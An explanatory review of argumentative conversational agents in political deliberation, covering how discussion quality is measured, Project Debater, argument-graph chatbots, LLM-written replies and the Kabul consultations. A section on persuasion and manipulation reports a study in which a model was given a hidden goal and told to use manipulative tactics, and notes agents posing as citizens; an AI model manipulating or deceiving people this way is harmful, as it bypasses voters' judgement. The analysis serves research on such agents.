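# Argumentative conversational agents in online political discussion: whether they improve deliberation and what can go wrong

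## What these agents are and how better discussion is measured

An argumentative conversational agent is a computer program that discusses a question with people in ordinary language and offers arguments or counter-arguments. Earlier agents chose their replies from a stock of arguments that people had written in advance, sometimes arranged as a graph of which argument attacks which. Since 2023 most have run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and write their replies word by word. Researchers have used such agents in citizen consultations, chat-room experiments and experiments during election campaigns. Nearly every case raises the questions of whether the agent improved political discussion and whether it manipulated people, favoured a side or replaced human participants.

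### Five roles

A *moderator* speaks to a whole group with some authority over it, while a *participant* speaks as an ordinary member. The text can be identical in both roles. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested ArgumentBot, a program that compares a group chat with a list of arguments and posts one that nobody has raised. Its messages appeared under the name "Alex (Moderator)" in some groups and "Alex" in others.

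An *opponent* argues one-to-one and takes the other side. *Developing a Conversational Agent's Capability to Identify Structural Wrongness in Arguments* describes an older system, Debbie, that came close to being one. It discussed the death penalty, gun control and gay marriage, and its main aim was to keep a meaningful exchange going until the person ended it.

A *private coach* works with one person before the discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, gave people seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew about a policy, what they were assuming and how someone on the other side might reason. The same people then discussed the policy in groups of three, without the chatbot. This coach only marginally fits the definition because it mostly asked questions and had instructions to stay neutral, but it is a useful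 comparison for agents that do argue.

A *campaigner* argues for one side. One early agent tried to change people's minds about eating meat by choosing, from a stock of arguments, one that matched each person's concerns. More recent campaigners work in elections. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes experiments in the US, Canada and Poland in which a chatbot supported one of the leading candidates.

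### The problem they are meant to solve

Online political discussion tends to draw on few views. People with more time, skill and interest take part more, platforms bring like-minded people together, and those who believe they are in a minority often stay silent. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) adds incivility, weak arguments, repetition and the habit of posting without reading others' posts to these problems. *Reason Against the Machine* (Shortall, Itten and colleagues, 2021) lists gender, social status and knowledge as the main factors that give some participants more weight than others.

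A good human moderator can do a lot about this, but there are too few of them. Shortall and colleagues cite an estimate of one moderator for every 20 users, which would mean 500 moderators for a consultation of 10,000 people. Moderators cost money, neutral ones are hard to recruit, and their own beliefs can influence the discussion. An agent can be used in every group at once very cheaply, but it may also be biased. The biases of 500 moderators would vary, while a single model could bring the same bias to every group.

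### What deliberation demands, and how coders score it

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, listen and are willing to revise their views before a decision. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) takes its standard from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for whom a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its consequences. This standard requires that anyone competent be allowed to take part. Speakers must justify what they ask for, consider the common good, respect other people and their arguments, mean what they say, and at least try to reach agreement. Behrendt and colleagues group these requirements under rationality, interactivity, equality and civility.

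Steenbergen and colleagues used this theory to build the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which is still the best-known way to score a transcript. Coders keep only the parts of the transcript that contain a demand (a proposal about what should or should not happen) and code each speech in seven categories.

| Category | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: someone interrupts the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
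| Level of justification | 0: a demand without a reason | 3: two or more complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to group interests | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect toward groups | 0: only negative statements | 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect toward demands | 0: only negative statements | 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0: the speaker ignores them | 3: the speaker acknowledges and values them |
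| Constructive politics | 0: the speaker holds to a position | 2: a compromise proposal that fits the agenda |

The index was tested on a debate on women's issues in the British House of Commons in February 1998. One member asked the government to keep supporting a programme but gave no reason, and scored 0 for justification. Another argued for taxing men and women separately because it would help abused women find the courage to leave home, and scored 2 for linking the demand to a result. Two coders working independently agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%. That figure slightly overstates the index's reliability, because some categories hardly varied in this debate (nobody complained of an interruption, and nobody offered a compromise). On the level of justification, probably the category closest to what people mean by a good argument, the coders agreed 73% of the time.

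Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of the index because a coder cannot observe what a speaker really wants. That choice is reasonable for members of parliament, but it matters a good deal for conversational agents, because a program that poses as a concerned citizen violates the sincerity rule in every message and could still earn top codes in all seven categories.

Hand-coding is slow, so researchers increasingly use LLMs instead. Li and colleagues had a model score each chat message three times, and checked the results against a second model and against human judgement on 108 messages. They needed these checks because the scoring model, Google's Gemma 4, also powered the coach and might favour phrasing that people had picked up from it. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) also has LLMs write the coding instructions, and treats agreement among several models as evidence that the criteria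 are reliable. However, models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

The political scientists Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers have not established what DQI score counts as high or low. Researchers can still use the index to tell whether one discussion was better than another, as they do in experiments.

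### Other measures, and why they disagree

A simpler approach is to count distinct arguments. Vuk and colleagues asked 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society about the use of AI in healthcare, turned the answers into a list of arguments, and counted how many of those arguments each participant mentioned. This measures breadth but reveals little about depth, since someone who names six considerations in passing scores higher than someone who works one through. The count depends on the list, which was also the source of the bot's suggestions.

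Participation balance can be measured by dividing each person's number of comments by the group average. If four people write 10, 6, 3 and 1 comments, the average is 5 and the ratios are 2, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. These ratios average exactly 1 in every group, however unequal, so only their spread shows an imbalance. Vuk and colleagues used this measure and report that ArgumentBot had no effect on participation balance, with every estimate very close to zero. If they compared the ratios themselves between conditions, a result near zero was close to guaranteed and is little evidence that the bot had no effect.

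Finally, researchers can ask participants how the discussion went. Ratings pick up things that no transcript contains, such as whether people felt heard, but they can miss real differences. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Online Discussions*, ran a ten-day online discussion with 1,356 people in Germany. In some groups the platform highlighted three "top comments", which either an AI model or chance had selected. Participants in those groups rated civility and rationality no higher than the control group did, yet preliminary coding of the comments suggested better discussion on one of the two topics, euthanasia. Part of the explanation may be that civility had nowhere to go: the control group already gave it 6.77 out of 7. (The Deliberative Reason Index also works from survey answers, and asks whether people who agree about the considerations agree about what to do.)

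These measures can therefore disagree even when each is accurate. In Vuk and colleagues' experiments, groups with the bot raised more distinct arguments, but participants in most versions of the larger experiment rated the discussion as less representative of different views. A bot that keeps bringing up missing arguments may well widen a discussion while also reminding people how much they had left out, or making the discussion feel less their own. Using four measures also gives researchers four chances of a favourable result, which is the main reason to look for preregistration, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Vuk and colleagues did this and named the count of arguments as their main outcome.

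### Opinion change is a different thing

An experiment in Geneva on political rights for foreigners suggests that opinion change is a poor measure of whether people listened to each other. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) compared groups whose members had to state a position at the outset, groups whose members did not, and groups that reflected first. Opinions changed most where nobody had to take a position, but participants in those groups learned nothing measurable and the quality of deliberation was poor. Group influence was also strongest there, so people were probably following each other.

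Discussion quality can also improve without people changing their views more. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the coached groups' discussions scored higher on the DQI, but their members' views moved no further overall than those of other participants. They moved 0.73 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.79 among people who had watched an irrelevant video. However, more of the coached participants' movement came before the discussion began.

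*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate conformity from reconsideration. If everyone drifts toward the middle, opinions converge but people stay in the same order, from most opposed to most in favour, whereas the order changes if some supporters and sceptics switch sides. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures this as the share of pairs of people who kept their order minus the share who swapped. In an online deliberation across 32 countries, τ on the median question was 0.248 for those who deliberated and 0.296 for a control group that only answered the two surveys, which means that about 62% of pairs kept their order in the deliberating group and 65% in the control group. So discussion did reshuffle opinions, but most of the reshuffling happened without it, because people answer the same question differently when asked again.

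Their analysis of a separate US event gives some support to the idea that reasons matter. Groups moved toward the side their members voiced, and the link was stronger where speakers backed their points with examples. New arguments made no detectable difference. The data are observational, so they cannot show that the examples caused the shift, but they are a reason not to treat a longer list of arguments as better reasoning.

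### Persuasion and manipulation

An agent can change someone's mind through persuasion or manipulation. Persuasion, in Simon's sense, works through reasons that a person can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or deceives the person's judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for influence of any kind and calls the benign form "rational persuasion", but makes much the same distinction. It adds that the process of manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails or leaves them no worse off.

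Philosophers have not drawn an exact line between persuasion and manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has counterexamples. Nagging, for example, is manipulative but hides nothing, and few people would call a graphic warning about smoking manipulation even though it works on the emotions. On almost any account, a conversational agent manipulates people if it uses a false identity or an invented statistic. It is harder to classify an agent that says only true things but conceals that its operator wants a particular result. This counts as manipulation on accounts based on hidden intentions, but may not on those based on bad reasons or false beliefs, although a one-sided selection of facts can also mislead. Akbulut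 and colleagues require transparent goals for rational persuasion, which seems the safer rule where votes are at stake.

The size of an opinion shift does not show whether a discussion improved. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health. They told it to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive or invent anything in another. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far people's opinions shifted. The researchers call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because it counts shifts caused by good arguments together with shifts caused by bad ones.

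### Reading an effect size

People's answers shift just from taking a survey twice, so a before-and-after difference is weak evidence of an agent's effect. A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to the agent or to a control group, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things that nobody measured. The choice of control determines what the comparison can show. On the German platform, participants who received a pop-up with an opposing comment picked by an AI model wrote an average of 12.7 comments, against 9.2 in the control group. But another group, whose pop-ups showed randomly chosen comments, wrote an average of 13.0, so the increase can't be credited to the AI's selection.

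Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread around their average. This gives a standardised effect, usually Cohen's *d*. For example, if people who talked with a chatbot end up 10 points higher on a 0 to 100 scale than the control group, and the SD is 28, then *d* = 10 / 28, or about 0.36. Simon reports an average difference of about 10 points from an experiment with more than 42,000 people in the UK. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.36 means that roughly 64% of the chatbot group score above the control group's midpoint, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. The average difference would be 10 points whether everyone moved 10 points or a fifth of them moved 50 and the rest did not move.

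The size of *d* depends on which SD a study divides by. Li and colleagues report *d* = 0.31 for the effect of their coach on discussion quality, and they explain that about 62% of coached groups scored above the median control group. This *d* describes groups, whose averages usually vary less than individuals do, so it is not directly comparable with a *d* of 0.31 for a shift in individual opinions. Goyal and colleagues report *d* = −1.64 for the reshuffling of opinions, although the typical difference in τ was only 0.043. Their *d* is large because they divided by the SD of the differences across 71 survey questions, and the effect was very consistent from one question to the next.

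## How an agent finds or writes its arguments

An agent can look up stored sentences, follow a graph of arguments or write each reply from scratch. The design determines which topics the agent can handle, how well its replies fit what the person just said, and whether anyone can trace a false claim to its source. Being able to trace claims matters a good deal when the subject is an election or a law.

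### Retrieving stored text: Project Debater

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012, aiming to have it debate a human champion live. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the system's four parts.

The first part searched for arguments. Before any debate, the system split about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexed them by their words and the people, places and Wikipedia concepts they mentioned. Once it had a motion, it retrieved sentences that probably contained a claim or evidence, ranked them with neural networks and classified each as for or against. It also searched for related concepts, so a motion about America's two-party system could bring up arguments about multi-party systems.

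A second part held general arguments that people had written or edited. For example, the argument that bans create black markets is useful in almost any debate about a ban. A classifier selected the families of arguments that suited the motion.

For rebuttal, the system listed claims its opponent might make. It transcribed the opponent's speech, checked which of those claims had come up and looked up an answer to each. If a claim wasn't on the list, the system could at most give a stock response to an emotive word such as "harmful". The system's last component removed duplicates, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and fitted them into a template, paragraph by paragraph. Across 78 test motions, 42% of the words came from newspapers and 27% from the store of general arguments. Just under 18% was canned text, and the rest was rebuttal.

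Project Debater first debated in public in February 2019, against the debating champion Harish Natarajan, on whether to subsidise preschool. The winner would be the side that persuaded more of the audience, which was a poor test because 79% of the audience already agreed with the machine's side. According to Nature Asia, the system had not yet won a debate when the research was published in 2021.

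The tests on 78 motions are better evidence. Crowdworkers rated opening speeches without knowing who or what had written them, and Project Debater beat every other fully automatic system, including a version of GPT-2, an early language model. Its scores were close to those of human experts but significantly lower. In a longer test, people read two of its speeches with a human expert's opposing speech in between. The average rating for "decent performance" was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions. However, this test was fairly easy to pass because it compared the system only with simple controls, such as a closing speech on the wrong motion.

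It failed mostly by choosing the wrong arguments. On a motion about artificial insemination, it offered arguments about livestock. On whether to subsidise athletes, it listed the health problems athletes suffer, which have little to do with subsidies. It often mistook which side an argument supported. It also ran short of material. In a further set of 36 motions, its three speeches averaged 1,496 words in the debates that went well and 793 in those that went badly, because the newspapers had too little on the topic or the system's strict filters removed relevant sentences.

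Slonim and colleagues assumed that no single model could easily do all this, but a single LLM can now write a whole debate from a short instruction. Project Debater is still a useful example of what a designer gets by restricting an agent mostly to existing sentences.

### When an argument stands

Chatbots that walk an argument graph draw on a theory from 1995, when the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed judging arguments only by which of them attack which. An *abstract argumentation framework* is a pair ⟨Args, →⟩, where Args is a finite set of arguments and B → A means that B attacks A. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (2026) gives the standard definitions for a set S of arguments:

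- S is *conflict-free* if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S *defends* an argument if S attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is *complete* if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
- S is *preferred* if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.

The most cautious set of arguments to accept is the *grounded* set, which *Understanding the Abstract Dialectical Framework (Preliminary Report)* (2016) defines using a function Def, where Def(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded set is found by applying Def to the empty set, then to each result in turn, until the result stops changing.

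Take three arguments about a carbon tax:

- A: we should have a carbon tax, because it cuts emissions.
- B attacks A: the tax hits the poor.
- C attacks B: a rebate returns the money to them.

Nothing attacks C, so the empty set defends it and Def(∅) = {C}. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so Def({C}) = {A, C}. Applying Def again adds nothing, so A and C are accepted and B is rejected.

Now someone attacks C with a new argument, D, that rebates arrive only after poor households have paid their bills. Nothing attacks D, so Def(∅) = {D}. D attacks C, the only attacker of B, so Def({D}) = {B, D}, and the process stops there. B and D are accepted, and A and C are rejected.

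An agent defending A must therefore answer B or D. It could attack D by pointing out that the first rebate goes out before the tax begins, which restores both C and A. Or it could attack B directly, perhaps with evidence that richer households would pay most of the tax, which restores A but leaves C defeated. A further argument in favour of the tax, however good, would not restore A, because B still stands. The theory's main practical attraction is that a chatbot can use it to find the replies that would make a difference.

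The theory can also leave a dispute open. If C and D attack each other, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded set is empty and there are two preferred sets, {A, C} and {B, D}. Each is a coherent position, and the graph gives no basis for choosing between them. Many political disagreements probably look like this. In the original example, {C} is admissible by itself, so someone can accept that a rebate would work and still withhold judgement on the tax. If the set must be complete, they have to accept A as well.

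Whether an argument "stands" in this sense does not depend on whether it is true, so an invented statistic stands if nobody has attacked it. Whoever decides which arguments attack which also strongly influences the outcome.

Dung's framework cannot express that one argument supports another. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex added support in the *bipolar* framework, a triple ⟨Args, attacks, supports⟩. *Bipolar in Temporal Argumentation Framework* (2019) explains that supports and attacks can combine. If E (poor households spend a larger share of their income on fuel) supports B, and B attacks A, then E indirectly attacks A. Adding support also means that a speaker can be inconsistent by supporting and attacking the same argument. *Collective Argumentation* (2021) defines a set of arguments as *safe* if it never attacks an argument that it contains or supports, which is a sensible requirement for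 an agent with hundreds of arguments to choose from.

### Walking an argument graph

The early chatbot that argued for eating less meat could not understand people's replies. In *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, Chalaguine and Hunter (2020) tried to fix this with a graph of 1,288 arguments about UK university fees, which they collected from crowdworkers. Their chatbot defended keeping the fees.

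When a person typed an argument, the program looked for the most similar one in the graph. It represented each text as a list of numbers and compared two lists u and v by the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the match was close enough, the program replied with one of the arguments that attack the matched argument. Otherwise, it used one of seven default arguments for keeping the fees, which crowdworkers had voted the best.

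The researchers tested two versions with 50 people each. The basic version picked an attacking argument at random. The "strategic" version first classified the person's concern (student finance, government finance, employment, free education or fairness) and replied with an attacking argument that addressed it, or a default argument if there was none. Twenty-three people who talked to the strategic version moved towards keeping the fees, compared with 4 who talked to the basic one. More of them found its arguments relevant (31 against 21), but about as many felt understood (15 against 16).

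That difference in persuasion is large, but matching concerns may not explain it. The concern classifier was trained partly on chats with the basic version, so those chats came first, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The strategic version also had more opportunities to fall back on the seven default arguments, which were the crowd's favourites, and it may have done better because it used them more often.

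The design's main weakness is that more than half of the chatbot's replies did not answer what the person had just said, even with 1,288 arguments on a single question. In the average chat, it made 12 arguments, of which 7 were defaults and only 5 came from the graph.

An agent can use a stock of arguments for aims other than winning. In *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues*, Farag and colleagues (2022) collected 183 conversations about veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination, in which a person played the chatbot and drew on a store of arguments. They wanted participants to become more understanding of people who disagreed with them, whether or not they changed sides. The researchers then compared two automatic systems, one that drew on arguments and one that drew on Wikipedia. The first was more engaging and clearer, but the two did about equally well at opening minds, so it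 isn't obvious that arguments help with this aim more than plain information does.

Developers still build graph chatbots. ArgChat's *User and methodological guide* describes a recent one, in which users mark each message as attacking or supporting an earlier argument. The program matches the message to its graph, works out which arguments hold up against the attacks on them, and uses a logic solver to find a stored reply that fits the rules of the dialogue. It uses an LLM only to propose links between a new argument and those already in the graph. If no stored argument fits, the program reports that it has no valid response. Agents in political discussion should probably report this more often, and LLMs rarely do so unprompted.

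The effect of an attack also depends on what a support arrow means. ArgChat uses a "deductive" reading, in which anyone who accepts a supporting argument must accept what it supports. An attack on B is then also an attack on everything that supports B. In the carbon tax example, the rebate (C) would therefore defeat E, the claim that poor households spend a larger share of their income on fuel, even though that claim is just as true with a rebate. The alternative "necessary" reading avoids this by treating E as something B depends on, so an attack on E threatens B, but an attack on B does not affect E.

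New arguments are added to ArgChat's shared graph and can appear in other people's conversations. This helps the graph cover more arguments, but it would also let an organised group plant arguments in everyone else's conversations. The guide recommends human inspection, mainly because the LLM can link arguments incorrectly and the matching step can merge two similar arguments that take different positions.

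### Writing replies with a language model

An LLM agent writes its arguments as it replies, so it needs no stock of them. Its operator writes a prompt that sets its role, its side and any limits on what it may do. The program adds the conversation so far and passes everything to the model. The model calculates how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The prompt can be very short. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) pasted in a post from an online forum and added little more than "You have one chance to change my view."

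This process doesn't look up arguments, so designers who want more control add material to the prompt. One option is a fixed list of arguments, like ArgumentBot's. Another is retrieval, in which the program searches a collection of documents and then tells the model to use the passages it finds. The agent in the 2020 Kabul consultation, which predates this kind of LLM, got some structure by sorting citizens' posts into issues, ideas and arguments before it replied.

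Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024), in *Auditing Counterfire*, tested retrieval on posts from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They gave three models each post with passages from news articles and Wikipedia, and asked for a counter-argument of about 120 words. The models mostly paraphrased the evidence, and only about a third of their words matched it, although an automatic measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.73. Someone checking such a reply therefore has to judge whether the paraphrase is fair, because searching for the sentence isn't enough. One model, Google's PaLM 2, argued for the opinion it was supposed to attack in about 10% of cases, much like Project Debater when it put an argument on the wrong side.

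| Design | Coverage | Relevance | Factual control | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | Topics that the archive covers well | Weak when a sentence comes from a different context | Few claims of its own, but sources can be wrong | Most sentences lead back to an article or a human editor |
| Argument graph | One topic per graph | Depends on matching; often falls back on defaults | People can check every argument beforehand | Each reply has a place in the graph |
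| LLM with a prompt only | Almost any topic | Usually high | Very little | None |
| LLM with a fixed list | Whatever is on the list | High if it picks the right item | People can check the list, though wording may drift | Each reply leads back to an item |
| LLM with retrieved evidence | Whatever the search finds | Usually high | Better, but the model can misstate a passage | A reader can compare the reply with the passages |

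Methods that give more control over an agent's arguments mostly cover fewer topics. In *Towards Flexible Argumentation with Conversational Agents*, Rach (2021) tried to achieve both control and coverage by using search engines to build argument structures automatically, so that an agent could discuss any topic on which the engine found suitable arguments. Crowdworkers' ratings suggested that this was feasible, but the results were not as good as those from a structure that people had annotated.

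Traceability seems the most important column for political use. A critic can read a whole graph or list and object to what is missing. The only way to look for bias in an LLM is to sample its replies, because nobody can read in advance everything it might say. A graph or list can still be just as one-sided as an LLM, since someone chose what to put in it.

### Style, evidence and human replies

Verma and colleagues also asked for replies in three styles. A "plain" reply concentrated on the evidence and on being convincing, a "reciprocal" one asked the reader questions, and a "justification" one relied on facts, common ground and references. They found that replies with more style contained fewer specific details, even when the style consisted of reporting facts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best of the models, word overlap with a human-written counter-argument was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 when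 the reply was plain, and 0.17 in either of the other styles.

Word overlap is a crude measure of content, because a good reply scores badly if it makes a different point from the human one. Human raters gave the plain replies higher median scores on grammar and logic, which lends some support to the finding. On an automatic scorer that grew out of Project Debater, the justification style scored highest, at 0.81 against 0.74 for plain replies.

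The researchers then asked 1,879 people to rank replies by GPT-3.5 against human ones. Human replies averaged about 2.2 in both styles, where a lower number is better, while GPT-3.5 averaged 2.56 with justification and 2.93 with reciprocity. So people preferred the human replies, which were more specific and less polite. (The abstract also states that people preferred reciprocal replies to evidence-based ones, but these averages point the other way.)

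Dönmez and Falenska got the opposite result with the same model. They took political and social posts from r/changemyview written before 2016, and used classifiers to compare LLM replies with human replies that had earned a "delta", the forum's mark for changing the poster's mind. Nearly every LLM reply expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like "I understand your perspective", but successful human replies seldom did. The LLM replies had 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge and 39% lower odds of appealing to something the writer and the poster had in common, the two features that best distinguished successful human replies from unsuccessful ones. Yet when crowdworkers compared 100 pairs of replies, they picked GPT-3.5's as more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of cases.

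Verma and colleagues gave the model a tight word limit, evidence it had to use and usually a style to follow, while Dönmez and Falenska let it write freely and at greater length. The human arguments in Dönmez and Falenska's comparison may also have been weaker. When a delta came at the end of a long exchange, the researchers counted all of the recipient's earlier messages as successful, so some raters may have seen one fragment of a longer argument. Neither experiment measured whether anyone changed their own mind, and Dönmez and Falenska's crowdworkers were guessing at a stranger's reaction.

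GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so neither result shows how current models compare with people. Newer models may still tend to reassure the reader, since Dönmez and Falenska suspect that this habit comes from training on human preferences, which is still common. The habit could mislead researchers as well as readers, because a phrase like "I understand your perspective" may count as respectful on the Discourse Quality Index without adding a reason.

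### Making a model argue by explicit rules

Some researchers want to tell LLMs how to argue rather than what to say. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) responds to the criticism that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which produce likely text without understanding it. Musi and colleagues accept that LLMs don't understand what they write, but want them to argue reasonably by following three principles: *relevance* (arguments that fit the context), *responsibility* (evidence for claims) and *freedom* (moves that keep the conversation open). Such an agent would be meant to exercise people's own critical thinking, without persuading them of any particular decision.

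The researchers' example of an unreasonable parrot is ChatGPT's answer to a child who wants to convince their parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT suggested a strategy and offered to draft a speech, but it did not ask why the child wanted the phone or mention any reason against buying one. When the researchers asked in the third person whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it gave a balanced list of considerations. The same difference could easily arise in politics, where people normally ask both "help me argue for this policy" and "is this policy a good idea?"

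Musi and colleagues propose dividing the agent into four characters within one prompt. The Socratic parrot questions the person's starting points, the Cynical parrot rebuts their arguments, the Eclectic parrot offers alternatives and the Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies. In one version, when a child says that all their friends have new phones, the Aristotelian parrot identifies an appeal to popularity and asks what a new phone would do for the child's education or safety.

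The researchers tried the prompt on three models but not on users. It tells the model to let all four parrots speak, but only two spoke in the example from Llama 3.1. More importantly, the prompt doesn't require evidence, so the one working example leaves out the principle of responsibility. The prompt may well make a model ask better questions, but it doesn't protect against false claims.

*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) presents a public website, argsbase.chat, built on this idea. A person proposes a topic and discusses it with two LLMs, while a third acts as moderator. The moderator sets the agenda, asks people to clarify vague terms and points out problems in reasoning. A fourth model takes no part in the conversation but keeps a running summary of points of agreement and open questions, along with a map of claims and the reasons for them. The map is a rough version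 of the argument graph, but a model draws it during the discussion instead of people preparing it beforehand.

Prompts alone did not make the moderator follow the turn-taking rules, so the developers moved some of those rules into ordinary program code, which now prevents anyone from speaking twice in a row. Different models also needed different instructions. One kept referring to the examples in its prompt until the developers removed them, and another followed long instructions poorly, so they gave it a shorter set. Code can enforce turn-taking because a computer can check it exactly, but the relevance of arguments and the fairness of summaries still depend on the models.

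Twelve people tried the website and filled in a questionnaire. All agreed that it was easy to use and helped them consider several perspectives, and 11 said they would like to use a similar system again. The study had no comparison group, so the results don't show whether the rules helped, or whether an ordinary chatbot or a printed list of arguments for and against would have done as well.

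## Kabul and Myanmar: an agent that mediates, supports and attacks

Researchers in Japan used the argument graph outside the laboratory in D-Agree, an online discussion platform with a conversational agent. Kabul's municipal government used the platform from September 2019 until the Taliban took the city in August 2021. In that time, more than 15,000 people posted over 71,000 opinions in 306 discussions, according to *A Study on Conversational AI Platform for Participatory Democracy* (Haqbeen, 2022), a thesis by one of the researchers. City officials tried the platform at a meeting in November 2019. On average, they rated its potential usefulness 3.03 out of 5 beforehand and their satisfaction with it 4.3 afterwards. The two ratings measure different things, so the higher second score doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

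*Argumentative Conversational Agents for Online Discussions* (Hadfi, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with the agent. The agent encouraged everyone in a large consultation in Kabul and took sides in a small student debate about Myanmar.

### How the agent chose its messages

The agent used the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS) to sort what people wrote. Kunz and Rittel published this scheme in 1970 for ill-defined problems that involve many parties. It has four labels. The question of how Kabul should deal with its rubbish is an *issue*, and a proposal for more collection points is an *idea*. "People wouldn't have to walk so far" is a *pro*, and "nobody would empty them" is a *con*.

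The agent then repeated the following loop:

1. It collected the posts and arranged them in a tree, with each reply under the post it answered.
2. A neural network calculated how probable each of the four labels was for each sentence, and the agent used the most probable one.
3. It updated the IBIS tree and turned it into a bipolar argument graph of supports and attacks.
4. It applied one of the tests from Dung's framework (admissible, complete or preferred) to work out which arguments stood.
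5. It picked a target and decided whether to mediate, support or attack.
6. It generated a message and posted it at that point in the discussion.

It ran every minute, but waited until people had posted four messages (three, in Haqbeen's account) before it posted one of its own.

A separate module set the agent's overall aim, using one of three policies. Under the *consensus* policy, the agent opens the discussion, mediates it and then steers it towards a conclusion. Under the *brainstorming* policy, it keeps asking participants for more, for example by thanking someone for an idea and asking about its drawbacks. Under the *voting* policy, which is for discussions where people can "like" posts, it comments on posts with few likes so that people look at them more closely. Both experiments used the consensus policy.

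The messages were much simpler than the system that produced them. Haqbeen explains that in Kabul the rules matched each IBIS label to a random sentence. In the Myanmar debate, a single rule decided whether the agent supported or attacked someone. The graph may have influenced which post received a reply, but none of the sample messages that Hadfi and colleagues published contains a reason for or against anything. A typical supporting message was "{issue} is a good perspective. Who else shares {name} perspective?", with the gaps filled from the person's post. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the effects of prompts and encouragement than about the effects of arguments.

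### The Kabul consultation

The municipality invited residents through its website and Facebook page, and 1,076 people registered, of whom only 76 (7%) were women. They discussed how Kabul should adopt the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and how to get citizens more involved in the city's affairs. The consultation ran from January 20 to March 18, 2020. People talked without the agent for the first half, then with the agent as a moderator that sent only supportive messages.

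People posted more ideas and pros in the second half, and fewer issues and cons. The abstract instead states that the agent increased the number of both ideas and issues, and the article's conclusion reports both a rise and a fall in issues. The abstract is probably wrong, because the results section and Haqbeen's thesis agree that there were more issues before the agent was introduced.

Hadfi and colleagues also report that the agent made people more responsive. The total response time was 2,017 seconds without the agent and 381 seconds with it. For each day, they took the times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ at which people posted and averaged the gaps between them:

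r = [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂) + … + (tₙ − tₙ₋₁)] / (n − 1)

Everything in the brackets cancels except the first and last times, which leaves r = (tₙ − t₁) / (n − 1). If people post 11 messages from 9:00 to 9:10, r is 60 seconds whether or not they answer each other. So r measures how close together the posts were, which is a sign of activity but not of people responding to one another. The totals appear to be sums of the daily averages, in which case one slow day can change them a lot. The first phase peaked on the sixth day, when posts were scattered.

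A bigger problem is that the two phases were consecutive. Discussions often begin with what is wrong and move on to what to do about it, so ideas might have outnumbered issues in the second month even without the agent. The researchers left the agent out of the first phase partly so that people could start the discussion and the agent could learn from what they wrote, which makes that phase a poor control. The participants may also have changed. Haqbeen describes the second invitation as another open call to the same "undefined network of people", so those who came back may have been the more committed residents. The COVID-19 pandemic was also spreading at the time. To isolate the agent's effect, the city could have opened several parallel discussions and activated the agent in a randomly chosen half.

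A follow-up in five Afghan cities had the same weakness, because the period with the agent again came second. Sahab, Haqbeen and Ito (2024), in *Conversational AI as a Facilitator Improves Participant Engagement and Problem-Solving*, asked 749 people about their city's opportunities and challenges in January and February 2022, with 15 days without the agent and then 15 days with it. Posts per person rose overall, significantly in Herat, Mazar-i-Sharif and Jalalabad but not in Kabul or Kandahar. Ideas and pros increased again, but so did cons, which had decreased in the first Kabul consultation. The number of issues did not change significantly. The increase in ideas and pros is therefore the only part of the pattern that has appeared in both studies.

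In the follow-up, three people in Kabul wrote 105, 122 and 171 posts, while the mean was 2.9. Leaving them out did not change the comparison between the phases, but an agent can raise the average number of posts without spreading participation more evenly.

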